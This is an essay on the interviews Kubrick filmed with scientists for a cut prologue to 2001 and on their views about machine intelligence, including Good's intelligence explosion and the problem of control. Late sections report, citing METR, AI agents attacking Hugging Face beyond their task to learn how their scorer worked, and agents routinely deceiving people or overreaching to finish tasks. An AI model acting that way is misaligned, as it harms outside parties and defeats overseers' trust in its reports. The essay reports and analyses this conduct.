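# The scientist interviews cut from Stanley Kubrick's 2001: A Space Odyssey, and what they said about machine and alien intelligence

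## How the interviews were filmed, cut, lost and published

Stanley Kubrick directed the 1968 science fiction film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and wrote it with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. In the film, people find an alien object on the Moon and send a spaceship, Discovery, to Jupiter to look for its source. HAL 9000, the talking computer that runs the ship, kills most of the crew on the way. One astronaut survives to reach whatever the aliens have left at Jupiter.

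In 1966 Kubrick sent an assistant to film interviews with 21 scientists and other thinkers about life elsewhere in the universe and the future of intelligence. Several also talked about artificial intelligence, which some called "machine intelligence". Kubrick planned to edit the interviews into a ten-minute black-and-white prologue to *2001*, but dropped the idea before the film came out. Nobody has found the footage since, but transcripts typed by his office survive. Jerome Agel printed eleven of the interviews in *The Making of Kubrick's 2001* (1970), and the website Scraps from the Loft has put those pages online. Anthony Frewin, Kubrick's assistant for many years, edited the full set for a book in 2005.

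### The fear of a monster picture

Frewin told the journalist Anthony Barnes that science fiction in the cinema of 1965 meant Flash Gordon, Buck Rogers and invaders from Mars, and that Kubrick worried people would take his picture for "just a bug-eyed monster film" (*2001: The Secrets of Kubrick's Classic*, Barnes 2005). He wanted scientists talking soberly on camera to show that the existence of extraterrestrial life was a legitimate question. Kubrick had a low opinion of other science fiction films. According to *Stanley Kubrick*, an article in Film Stories, Clarke once pressed him to watch the 1936 film *Things to Come*, and Kubrick told him afterwards that he would never again see anything Clarke recommended.

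The worry was reasonable. In *The Myth of Progress*, the historian Robert Poole (2018) dates the first serious paper on extraterrestrial intelligence in a mainstream scientific journal to 1959, only five years before Kubrick and Clarke began work. The physicist Philip Morrison, who co-wrote that paper, became one of the interviewees. Poole writes that Kubrick and Clarke also had a larger aim, which they said was to prepare the public for the impact of meeting another intelligence.

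### Letters, refusals and the twenty-one

Kubrick was busy shooting the film from December 1965 to July 1966, according to Nathan Abrams's *What was HAL?* (2017). Roger Caras, vice president of Kubrick's company, Polaris Productions, and the film's publicity representative in America, was responsible for the interviews. Caras sent the invitations, though Film Stories credits Kubrick with writing them. Frederick Ordway, a consultant on the film and co-author of *Intelligence in the Universe*, helped choose whom to invite.

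Kubrick's papers are now at University of the Arts London, and the catalogue gives a fair idea of how the interviews were organised. The file *Caras, Roger*, for January to August 1966, has a draft of the invitation and a list of people to approach. The main file, *Documentary Prologue*, has the scientists' letters, the lists of questions, travel arrangements, shooting schedules and notes on hiring crews and equipment. *Are We Alone?*, by the blogger Matthew Hunt (2006), describes Caras going around the world with a 35mm camera, though the notes on crews suggest that he had help.

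The *Prologue* correspondence at University of the Arts London runs from 31 January to 28 October 1966. The university's folder for the astronomer Fred Whipple covers February to May of that year and includes his agreement to appear and a letter thanking him, so Caras had probably filmed him by the end of May.

Wernher von Braun, the German rocket engineer at NASA, and the astronaut John Glenn refused to be interviewed. Their refusals are kept in University of the Arts London's file *Wernher Von Braun and John Glenn*, along with Kubrick's copy of a "status book" that recorded who had agreed. Carl Sagan, then a young astronomer and later famous for the television series *Cosmos*, asked for editorial control and a percentage of the film's takings. Barnes reports that Kubrick's side turned him down. Caras must therefore have approached at least 24 people to get his 21 interviews. Poole writes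 of "dozens" of interviews, but the archive's catalogue and Frewin both give 21.

Eighteen of the names are easy to establish. The eleven whom Agel printed are:

- the Soviet biochemist Aleksandr Oparin
- the astronomers Harlow Shapley, Frank Drake, Fred Whipple and Francis Heyden, the last of them also a Jesuit priest
- the physicists Gerald Feinberg, Jeremy Bernstein, Freeman Dyson and Philip Morrison
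- Frederick Durant, who ran the astronautics side of the Smithsonian's air and space museum
- Norman Lamm, a New York rabbi and professor of Jewish philosophy

Barnes adds the writer Isaac Asimov, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the British astronomer Sir Bernard Lovell, the mathematician I. J. ("Jack") Good and the physician Constantine Generales. The psychologist B. F. Skinner appears in the publisher's description of the 2005 book. University of the Arts London's file *Dr Marvin Minsky* contains letters thanking Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for taking part. The other three names are in neither Agel's book nor the archive's summary of the prologue.

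Although the film features HAL, only two people on the list, Good and Minsky, worked on machine intelligence. Both also advised on the film, and Agel printed neither interview.

### What Caras asked

The archive has the question lists, but very few of the questions have been published. Agel kept three in his 31 pages, none of them about computers. One, to Shapley, was about the arguments against life on other planets. The other two, to Dyson, were about travelling backwards in time and which parts of the physical universe nobody yet understands.

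The answers suggest what some of the other questions were. At least six of Agel's eleven speakers discuss whether aliens visited the Earth in the past, which is unlikely to be chance. Feinberg, Dyson and Bernstein all compare electronic machines with biological ones, and Feinberg begins one answer by saying that he doesn't think "the outlook for electronic machines is so poor, either". The "either" makes little sense unless somebody had just put the pessimistic case to him. Feinberg and Durant both discuss mental illness in machines, a subject that a physicist and a museum official are unlikely to have each raised unprompted. And when Feinberg hopes that the superintelligent machine "isn't literally mankind's last invention", he seems to be repeating a phrase from the question.

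If these guesses are right, the questions were very close to the script. Abrams quotes a screenplay draft of February 1966, the month after the first invitations, in which Kubrick described HAL as "a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure". Durant, on camera, considered whether machines might one day feel pain and pleasure. Kubrick wrote to Caras on 31 August 1966, according to Cinephilia & Beyond's *We are badly in need of a mad computer expert*, to ask whether IBM, which was giving the production technical help, realised that the story had "a psychotic computer" at its centre. So Caras was handling the sensitive matter of HAL as well as taking the questions to the scientists. This does not prove that Kubrick used the interviews as research for the character, and the question lists in London would be the place to check.

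### Two accounts of the cut

A ten-minute prologue would have given each of the 21 interviewees less than half a minute. Dyson's printed answers alone would take about ten minutes to read aloud, so the prologue could only have used a small part of the interviews Caras brought back.

Frewin told Barnes that the film "got longer and longer" until Kubrick saw that there would be no time for a prologue and that the story would have to stand on its own. Agel gives a different version, which he attributes to Kubrick himself. After the first screening for MGM studio executives, in Culver City, California, Kubrick decided that opening with a prologue "wasn't a good idea" and cut it at once.

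The two accounts do not really conflict, since a director can learn from a screening that a film is too long. But Agel deserves more weight on the timing, because he wrote within two years of the event and cited Kubrick, whereas Frewin spoke 37 years after it. Agel's version also fits the chronology in Abrams, who places the decision between November 1967 and the summer of 1968. In those months Kubrick also cut the voice-over narration, an entire score by the composer Alex North, test footage of aliens and most of the explanatory dialogue. The first complete print was ready in March 1968, and the film premiered on 2 April. If the executives saw that print, the prologue stayed in the film until a few weeks before the premiere.

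Kubrick may also have cut the interviews because they explained too much, a motive that Abrams's list suggests but neither account mentions. He told *Playboy* in 1968 that he did not want to give viewers "a verbal road map" to the film, and ten minutes of professors explaining extraterrestrial life would have given them one.

It is unclear whether the executives saw the prologue. Den of Geek's *The Lost Prologue of 2001* says Kubrick "apparently" included it in the version he showed them, but gives no source. Agel's wording fits that account, but it fits equally well with Kubrick watching the film without a prologue and deciding not to add one. No one has described seeing it, and Barnes states flatly that the interviews were never screened. It isn't even certain that Kubrick finished an edit. The archive's catalogue describes a ten-minute documentary "made in 1966", while Agel mentions only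 a plan. The idea lasted long enough for somebody to draw up a list of the scientists for the film's credits, which survives in University of the Arts London's *Prologue: Scientists' Credits*, a file that begins in October 1966.

According to the publisher's description of Clarke and Frewin's *Are We Alone?* (2005), Kubrick wanted to include snippets of the interviews in the film "alongside the narrative". This is probably just loose wording, since Agel, the archive and Frewin himself all describe an opening sequence.

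### From the typist to the bookshop

Kubrick's secretary, Vicky Ward, prepared the transcripts to help him edit. More than one set existed. The credits file contains a memo to Kubrick listing the transcripts that Polaris held, and full texts of the Lovell and Good interviews are among the scientists' letters. Agel may have got his eleven transcripts from the Polaris copies.

Decades later Frewin spent a long time looking for the interview footage, hoping to put it on a DVD of *2001*, but found nothing. He told Barnes that it probably still exists, mislabelled among other reels in some laboratory, because Kubrick "never threw anything away" and had kept his chequebook stubs since the 1940s. Kubrick's habit is better evidence of what he kept at home than of what a laboratory or studio kept for him. Barnes's newspaper ran his article under a line about "never-seen-before footage", although there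 was none.

Frewin did find four ring-binders of typed transcripts. Elliott & Thompson published all the interviews in a 320-page edition in 2005. University of the Arts London's file *Are We Alone?* holds the correspondence about making the book, including some with Ordway, who had helped to pick the interviewees in 1966. Ashgrove Publishing reissued the book in June 2018 as Frewin's *Are We Alone* (2018), which has 265 pages. Earlier that year, the film-maker Patrick McGrady exhibited six short films based on the transcripts in *Kubrick's Lost Prologue* (2018) at the London College of Communication. They ran to eleven minutes, about the length Kubrick had planned.

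The publicity in 2005 presented the material as lost for almost forty years, but this was true of only about half of it. Hunt complained at the time that Agel had already published some of the interviews, and that Frewin acknowledged this only "in the briefest possible way", in his bibliography. He also pointed out that most of Frewin's introduction had already appeared in the catalogue of a Kubrick exhibition in Frankfurt. The complaint is fair, but Agel's book was out of print by then and had never included Good, Minsky, Asimov, Mead or Skinner.

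### How far to trust the words

Agel called his texts "partially edited" and did not elaborate. Removing the questions does the most damage, because a reader of the 1970 selection often can't tell whether a speaker volunteered an opinion or gave it in reply to a leading question.

The transcripts also contain plain errors. Durant's interview opens with the remark that it is "hard to imagine that life could exist on this planet", given the billions of stars. He must have meant *only* on this planet, and the missing word reverses the meaning. Morrison says he does not believe in travel "faster than time", where he surely meant light. Shapley, describing a famous experiment on the origin of life, refers to "chronographic analysis", but the technique was chromatography. Some of these may be slips of the tongue, but they look more like a typist's mistakes in transcribing a soundtrack by ear. The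 copy on Scraps from the Loft adds scanning errors, mostly stray letters and figures, though its wording on page 48 agrees with a separate scan of *The Making of Kubrick's 2001*.

Dates mentioned in the interviews are a further check on when they were recorded. Whipple recalls the launch of the first V-2 rocket "back in 1944, twenty-two years ago", which gives the expected year, 1966. Durant compares faster-than-light travel to the way solid-state electronics would have struck "scientists of 1869". Someone looking back exactly a century would have said 1866 in 1966, and 1869 in 1969, when Agel's book was presumably in preparation. Durant or Agel may therefore have revised the passage for publication, but this inference rests on a single number, which could be a misprint or an arbitrary choice. Comparing Agel's page with the 2005 edition or the typed transcript in London should settle it.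 The date matters because Durant is one of the few speakers in the 1970 selection who predicts anything about computers, and he puts the handing over of state decisions to machines "more than a decade away" without giving a year.

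## I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky on machines that surpass people

Good and Minsky knew more about computers than anyone else on Kubrick's list, but their interviews are among the hardest to find. They have appeared in print only in the 2005 edition and its reissue, and nobody writing about the book or the film seems to have quoted either interview. A newspaper paraphrased a little of Good's, but there is no paraphrase of Minsky's. Anyone who wants the exact words needs the book or, in Good's case, the typescript in London.

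### What Good said on film

Shortly before the 2005 edition came out, Barnes reported that some of the interviewees had expected "ultra-intelligent" computers that might have personality traits. He attributed the remark about personality to Good. The term "ultra-intelligent" was probably Good's too, since he had used it in print the year before the interviews. Good stood by his comments in 2005. "My Windows 98 computer tells lies and often forces me to shut down improperly," he said, adding that we would call such behaviour neurotic in a human.

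In the sense the joke illustrates, a computer has a personality as soon as people find it natural to describe its behaviour in the words they use for each other, whether or not the computer feels anything. Kubrick intended HAL to have more than a personality in this sense.

Good also suggested that telepathy might be the next stage of human evolution. Barnes says Kubrick accepted this idea at the end of *2001*, where the human body becomes redundant, but the link is weak. Nothing in the ending requires telepathy, and Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), which Abrams names as one of the works behind the film, already finishes with the last human children merging into a single mind. Kubrick did bring up telepathy in his interview with Playboy (1968), but he was speculating about godlike aliens.

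### The ultraintelligent machine

Good's papers are a much better record of what he thought about machines in the mid-1960s, though he may not have repeated any of it to Caras. He was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War at Bletchley Park, where he also helped with Colossus, one of the first electronic computers. Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that IBM later asked Good to evaluate the perceptron, an early machine that used a network of artificial neurons to learn to recognise simple patterns.

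That work led him to the idea that made him famous. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine could design a better one, an "explosion" would clearly follow. He wrote that it might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

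He gave the full argument six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The reasoning has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
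3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".
4. Human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Writers who quote the last step often cut the proviso. Clarke omitted it in Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* also omits it. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces a fuller text, in which Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously.

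Good's definition starts with a machine far more intelligent than any human, so he needed a reason to think that anyone would build one. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had objected that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because the usual method of making human brains was easier. In a passage that Barrat quotes, Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical. But if people could build it at all, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though that figure was a guess. He expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry with many parts working at once, and the field did move in that direction.

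### Where the argument could fail

The third step is the weakest, because if improvements get harder quickly enough, each machine can design a better one without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose that we could measure intelligence on a single scale, that the first machine designs a successor one unit better than itself, and that each later gain is half the one before. Every machine then designs a better machine, as Good requires, but the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Their total never reaches 2, so intelligence levels off.

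Good's premises also don't determine how fast the machines would improve. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last. If the first redesign takes one year, the second two years and the third four, then after *n* redesigns the machines are 2ⁿ times as capable as at the start and 2ⁿ − 1 years have passed, so capability rises in a straight line. If the first redesign takes one year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the machines would get through any number of generations in under two years. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how hard machine design becomes and how much faster the better designers work, and Good's argument doesn't establish either.

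Good's machine outdoes "any man however clever", but it might not outdo the thousands of people who design computers, working together with laboratories and factories. It would also have to wait for somebody to build and test its designs.

Good's claim about the last invention is easier to defend than his claim about an intelligence explosion. A machine that far surpassed everyone at every intellectual task would also surpass them at inventing, even if it never designed anything cleverer than itself. People would have little left to invent, though they would still have to control the machine.

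Good's argument about control is nearly circular. He expects people to learn how to keep the machine docile by asking it, but they can rely on its answer only if it is already docile. His 1959 formula was better because it put the decision about the machine's aims before the intelligence explosion, although he didn't explain how to give a machine an aim.

### The forecast and the change of mind

Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. In a 1962 chapter, which Barrat also quotes, he expected intelligent machines to make useful political and economic suggestions. He thought they would need to, because their own existence would cause overpopulation and unemployment.

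Good later turned pessimistic. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant. In it Good recalled his opening sentence about the survival of man and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He believed international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings."

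Good changed his mind about the outcome, but he still believed that machines would surpass us, since he could hardly have expected them to take over otherwise. His change of mind also seems inconsistent with what he told a newspaper seven years later, that he stood by what he had said in 1966. Perhaps the filmed interview never touched on human survival, or perhaps nobody asked him about that part of it; the transcript would show which.

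### Minsky on consciousness and speech

Clarke's article for *Playboy* quotes a long passage by Minsky without saying where or when he wrote it. Minsky expected that as machines improved, people would begin to see in them everything they call consciousness, intuition and intelligence. He thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become "nearly as intelligent as we are and then stop". He believed the presence of superior beings would change human life utterly, whether or not people kept some sort of control, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke called that last phrase "ominous".

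Minsky's claim is more modest than Good's and harder to attack, because it doesn't assume a runaway process. It rests only on the observation that nobody has given a reason why progress should stop at the human level. His prediction about consciousness is more doubtful. He said that we would see "the phenomena associated with" the word, but a machine might show all of those without having any experiences.

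In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, a Web of Stories interview filmed in January 2011, Minsky recalls that Kubrick turned up one day, on a tour of laboratories, to find out whether computer graphics were good enough to use in the film. They weren't, and animators drew HAL's screens by hand. Kubrick later invited Minsky to the studio and proposed a game of chess, which Minsky declined.

Kubrick didn't tell Minsky much of the story, but asked him whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. Minsky replied that their voices would be very good, but he doubted they would understand what they were saying very well. He told the interviewer that this "turned out to be true", which is fair for 2001. HAL, however, understands everything it says and much of what the crew try to hide from it, so Kubrick ignored Minsky's advice if he had it in time to use it.

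Kubrick did take a suggestion from Minsky about hardware. In *I created part of "2001"* (2011), Minsky describes a sketch, probably on the back of an envelope, of the mechanical hands on Discovery's small repair craft, and says Kubrick built exactly those. He puts the whole consultation at about three days. The BBVA Foundation's *‘2001’ and artificial intelligence* (2018) dates Kubrick's approach to Minsky to the late 1960s. That is too loose, because the crew needed the hands before main shooting ended in July 1966.

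### Did the interviews shape HAL?

Kubrick was looking for help with the film's computer months before Caras invited any scientists to appear on film. In a memo of 22 September 1965, printed in BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’*, he told Caras that he badly needed a computer expert to advise on dialogue and jargon. He wanted someone forward-looking, not a "stick-in-the-mud", and asked whether IBM could lend him someone from England. Good worked in Oxford and had done work for IBM, so he would have suited the job, but nothing published seems to connect him with the memo.

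HAL's personality almost certainly came before Good's filmed remark about personality. Abrams found that in drafts of the script HAL is "neurotic" and a "hypochondriac", and feels anger and guilt. He cites a set of Kubrick's notes dated 21 October 1965, a screenplay Kubrick had finished by mid-December, and the screenplay in which HAL is a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure. Kubrick worked on that last screenplay from 4 October 1965 to 25 February 1966. The surviving correspondence about the prologue starts only on 31 January 1966, so Caras would have had less than four weeks to reach Good or Minsky, film him and get a transcript to Kubrick before that work ended.

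The case for some influence rests on later events. Douglas Trumbull, who worked on the film's visual effects, recalls in AMC's *James Cameron's Story of Science Fiction Q&A* that Kubrick came up with HAL's turn against the crew midway through production. Caras's letters partly support this. In September 1966 he told Kubrick that he had explained "the change in the script" to IBM some time before, and had phoned the company again that day and made clear that HAL causes deaths. So HAL's neurosis may date from 1965 and the murders from 1966, when Caras was filming the scientists.

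Kubrick could keep revising HAL after shooting ended, because the character is a voice and a red light. Abrams quotes a biographer's account that Kubrick spoke HAL's lines to the cast over a loudspeaker, and that somebody rewrote them before the actor Douglas Rain recorded the final voice. An interview filmed as late as the autumn of 1966 could therefore still have changed a line. But nobody has matched any of HAL's lines to a transcript, and the dates when Caras filmed Good and Minsky do not seem to have been published.

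Good's and Minsky's ideas could also have reached the film without the interviews. History of Information reports that Kubrick consulted Good on computing and artificial intelligence during the filming, but gives no details of what Good told him. Kubrick's office had probably read Good too, since Feinberg's answer about mankind's "last invention" suggests that the phrase was in the question. Clarke knew both men's work. In his novel of *2001*, published in 1968, "Minsky and Good" discover in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically, which leads to HAL. By the end of 1968 Clarke was also citing Good's paper "Can an Android Feel Pain?" Ordway, who was on the production by August 1965, had co-written a book in which, as Clarke quotes it, a general-purpose computer "can think in every sense of the word". Kubrick could therefore have learned from Clarke or Ordway, without an interview,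 that a computer might have a mind.

### How Kubrick explained HAL in 1968

After the film came out, Kubrick told the journalist William Kloman that HAL had emotions because "most advanced computer technologists" thought machines more intelligent than men might have them. He added that emotions could be "a useful short-cut to forming attitudes" (*In 2001, Will Love Be a Seven-letter Word?*, *The New York Times*, 14 April 1968).

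Kubrick made a stronger claim to the critic Joseph Gelmis, in an interview based on meetings in 1968 and letters in 1969. Far Out's *Stanley Kubrick’s astute prediction regarding the future of AI* quotes him as saying that most advanced computer theorists believed a machine that was smarter than man and could learn from experience would inevitably develop a range of emotions equivalent to ours. He explained that HAL had an "acute emotional crisis" because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible.

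Kubrick may have been thinking of Good and Minsky, but he named nobody, and two people would not make up "most" of the profession. Minsky expected machines to have consciousness and Good expected them to have personality, but neither is on record in this period as calling emotions inevitable. Kubrick also made loose claims about scientific consensus in the same interview. He told Kloman that the newly discovered radio pulses from space, which came from spinning neutron stars, pointed to highly advanced civilisations, and that "it's generally thought" that an advanced species becomes part machine and then all machine.

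His two explanations of HAL also differ. In the first, engineers install emotions because they are useful. In the second, emotions develop by themselves in any machine that is clever enough and learns. One of the astronauts in the film gives a television interviewer a third explanation. He says the programmers made HAL seem emotional so that the crew would find it easier to talk to, and he doesn't think anyone can truthfully answer whether the feelings are real.

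## Feinberg, Dyson, Durant and Bernstein on whether machines could think, feel and want

Four of the speakers in Agel's 1970 selection, as Scraps from the Loft reproduces it, discussed intelligent machines. Gerald Feinberg, a physicist at Columbia University, spoke about them most. Freeman Dyson was a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Jeremy Bernstein taught physics at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey and wrote for *The New Yorker*, and Frederick Durant worked at the Smithsonian. Feinberg, Dyson and Durant each thought people might one day build a machine with something like human intelligence, but they disagreed about what it would be made of and whether it would have wishes of its own.

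### Wires and nerves

Feinberg's case for electronic machines was their speed. He said information moves through them at close to the speed of light, while nerve impulses travel at "a few hundred feet a second". Light covers about 984 million feet in a second, so if an impulse covers 300, the machine's signals are roughly 3.3 million times faster. An impulse at that speed takes about 1/600 of a second to cross six inches of brain. Light travels about 310 miles in that time, so a machine 310 miles across could send a message from one side to the other as quickly as a brain can.

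But the computers of 1966 were already much faster than nerve cells, and they were hopeless at recognising a face. Dyson (2019) pointed out in *The Brain Is Full of Maps* that people do it in about a quarter of a second without conscious effort. A nerve cell takes a few thousandths of a second to respond, so the brain has time for perhaps a hundred steps in sequence. The fastest computers of 1966 could do hundreds of thousands of operations in that time and still fail. The brain makes up for its slowness by doing a vast number of things at once and by using methods that no programmer then knew.

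Faster signals therefore don't help a machine with a bad method, because it only reaches the wrong answer sooner, but they could help one with a good method enormously. A machine that thought as a person does, but 3.3 million times faster, would do a year's thinking in about ten seconds. Feinberg was right, since he claimed only that speed was a very great advantage and that he saw no reason why people couldn't use it.

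Dyson took the opposite view. He didn't believe that electronic machinery would "go very much further than it is now", because it seemed to have natural limitations that left it far short of the human mind. He doesn't specify these limitations in the text that Agel printed, so there is little argument to test. He expected much more from biology. He thought that once people learned to build machines out of biological materials, they would probably be able to create intelligence, and that the result would look more like a living organism than a computer. He also said that he might be "completely wrong".

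He was, about electronics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, which runs on electronic circuits in silicon chips. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. It was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day.

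Dyson was wrong to say that electronics would stop well short of the human mind, since a machine has now helped to settle a question that defeated mathematicians for 167 years. Terence Tao also underestimated machines. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Dyson's narrower claim, that nobody could use "existing types of electronic machinery" to build anything that resembled a human mind, is easier to defend, because Claude may not resemble one very closely. Williams suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, so an AI that proves great theorems could still struggle to plan a wedding. Even in mathematics, the proof doesn't put machines out of human reach, since Alessandro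 Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which mathematicians are still working through.

Dyson kept his doubts for the rest of his life, though he changed the reason for them. Before a lecture in Dublin, he told The Irish Times, in *We are on the wrong track with artificial intelligence*, that artificial intelligence had failed because it was using digital devices to imitate the brain, which is analogue. A digital machine turns everything into numbers, whereas an analogue one works directly with smoothly varying quantities, as a film camera does with light. In *I Could Be Wrong*, Dyson (2015) wrote that he didn't believe thinking machines existed or were likely in the foreseeable future. He added that if he was wrong, "as I often am", his thoughts on the question were irrelevant. In 2019 he called artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, a "crude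 digital imitation" of a natural process.

This later argument is more modest than the one Dyson gave in 1966. It no longer depends on living tissue, because engineers can build analogue circuits out of electronic parts. It still has a gap, because a crude imitation may be good enough. The philosopher David Chalmers found a second gap during the 2019 discussion. Dyson thought the brain compared whole images directly, without breaking them into parts. Chalmers asked how it could do that without quantum effects, since any ordinary mechanism must at some level work on the parts. Dyson answered that it was "one of the big mysteries". If brains do work on the parts, a digital machine could in principle copy the steps. Dyson had said "I'm just prejudiced" a few minutes earlier, after agreeing that the power of purely digital methods was an open question.

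Dyson died in 2020 at the age of 96. Horgan (2024), in *Freeman Dyson's Disturbing Scientific Theology*, remembers him as one of the early thinkers to explore the idea that intelligent machines will surpass the people who made them. This fits what Dyson said about biological machines in his interview for Kubrick, but not what he said about electronic ones.

Feinberg was most excited by a less dramatic hope, that "fairly soon" people and machines would have an intellectual relationship in which each contributed the kinds of thinking it did best. Alpöge and Claude's proof, sixty years later, is a good example. Such a partnership lasts only while people are still better at something, but Feinberg also expected superintelligent machines, and he didn't say what people would contribute once those existed.

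### Pain, pleasure and a matter of words

Bernstein said that modern biology had made the distinction between living and non-living material "almost arbitrary". If people could make machines in test tubes instead of electronics factories, he said, it would be almost arbitrary whether to call the products machines or living animals. Dyson expected biologists to create intelligence, and he similarly thought that whether to call it machine intelligence was "a matter of words".

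They were probably right about the words, but some questions remain whichever word people choose. If a laboratory grew a creature that flinched when cut, calling it a machine or an animal wouldn't change how likely it was to be in pain. Bernstein argued that a living thing could be manufactured like a machine, but it doesn't follow that an ordinary computer, made of metal and silicon, could feel or think.

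Feinberg saw the difficulty more clearly. He thought it very unlikely that an intelligent machine would think as people do, so checking whether it worked like a brain wouldn't show whether it was conscious. He suggested looking instead for "some kind of functional relation" between what the machine and the brain do. An aeroplane and a bird, for example, fly by different means, but both stay up. This test works well for flying, which anyone can see from outside, but much less well for consciousness. As with Minsky's prediction, a machine might show all the outward signs and feel nothing. Feinberg admitted that he didn't know what criterion people would use.

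Durant was more willing to imagine a machine with feelings. He thought engineers might build counterparts of human emotions into a computer if they found that doing so had "some value". Kubrick's first explanation of HAL's emotions, in 1968, was similar. Durant also suggested that a machine that felt pain and pleasure might become upset or have neuroses, and might need rest periods and a chance to "reconsider" its reactions.

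Durant's argument begins with machines that might "feel" pain and pleasure, shifts to machinery "simulating such emotions", and then returns to machines that feel. The usefulness of emotions is a reason to build only the simulation, since a machine that slows down and protects a damaged part gets the practical benefit of pain whether or not it feels any. Durant still needed a reason to think that the feeling would come with the behaviour. He may have doubted the whole project, because he ended by preferring to build something without "the weaknesses of man".

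### Feinberg's unmotivated machine

Feinberg didn't think superintelligent machines would decide that humanity was "unnecessary for the proper order of things", though he said some people worried about this. As far as he could see, machines were "unmotivated", however intelligent, and any motives had to come from outside, presumably from us. Even if they began to improve themselves, as in Good's intelligence explosion, the results would be "as much our inventions as theirs".

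This answers one version of the fear well. People have hunger, jealousy and ambition because those feelings helped their ancestors survive and have children. A computer has no such ancestry, so there is no reason to expect a chess program to resent losing and turn on its owner.

It is a poor answer to another version, in which the machine does what people asked but causes harm by how it does it. Williams recalls a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Somebody asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it converts the solar system into computing equipment to work on the problem. The AI's only motive is the harmless-sounding one that people gave it. But more computing power helps with almost any hard problem, so a machine with a harmless goal can still have a reason to seize everything in reach.

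Claude has since helped to prove the hypothesis without disturbing the solar system, but there are real examples on a smaller scale. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face, though they recognised that this wasn't part of their task. They seem to have done it mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

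Feinberg's case is stronger against the specific worry that machines will decide to push people aside. In a progress report for June 2026, METR (2026), which tests AI models independently, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached in order to finish the task or appear to. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The agents in July were likewise trying to pass a test. This gives Feinberg some support, but only from the machines of 2026, and his claim was about superintelligent ones.

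Motives that come "from the outside" also need not come from us. People give the first machine its motives, but if that machine designs a second one, the second machine's motives come from the first machine. After ten generations, people may have had no direct say in any of the last nine. Feinberg could reply that the whole series is still our invention, and we would deserve the credit or blame for it. But being responsible for the machines doesn't mean we could control them, just as a man who starts a forest fire can't necessarily put it out.

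Feinberg's reassurance also depends on nobody building the machines that Durant and Dyson described. A machine that felt pain would have a motive of its own, to make the pain stop. One grown from living material might have drives too, since every animal we know of has them. Durant and Dyson didn't draw this conclusion, and Durant seemed to think a distressed machine needed a rest.

Feinberg did allow for mental illness in machines. He called robot psychology "an impossible subject" for the time being, but suspected that machines' mental diseases might be easier to treat than people's, and that one computer might act as psychiatrist to another. He gave no reason, but a decent one is that an engineer can copy a machine, try a treatment on the copy and go back to an earlier version if it fails, which a doctor can't do with a patient. The idea of a computer psychiatrist is no longer fanciful.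 The agents in the Hugging Face attack left so many long records that METR's investigators gave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable". That is a serious problem for Feinberg's scheme, because the computer psychiatrist may have the same faults as its patient.

### Whether to build them

Of the four, only Durant suggested putting machines in charge of anything. He expected people to teach them routine acts first and then simple judgments, and he thought no one could predict further than that from the technology of the day. More complex decisions would follow, perhaps approaching those of an intelligent person. Eventually a machine might decide more rationally than people do, and a government could turn over "certain State decisions" to it.

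He didn't say which decisions, and it makes a difference. A machine might well be better than a minister at working out how to cut traffic deaths by a tenth at the lowest cost. But greater rationality doesn't settle whether to spend the money on roads or on hospitals, because that depends on what people want and whose wishes count for most. If Feinberg was right that a machine's motives come from outside, somebody would have to choose its aims before handing over the decision, and would already have made much of the decision by doing so.

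Feinberg and Dyson both thought that people might also make themselves cleverer. Feinberg expected genetics to make it possible to produce human beings who think "better and faster". Dyson noted that people forget things and learn slowly, and he hoped science could improve their brains until they could learn many languages and understand everything known in science. He hoped to do this without radically changing anyone's morals or personality, but thought unforeseen effects were very likely, perhaps including new forms of neurosis. He thought it should be done "extremely carefully", and the prospect left him partly excited and partly afraid.

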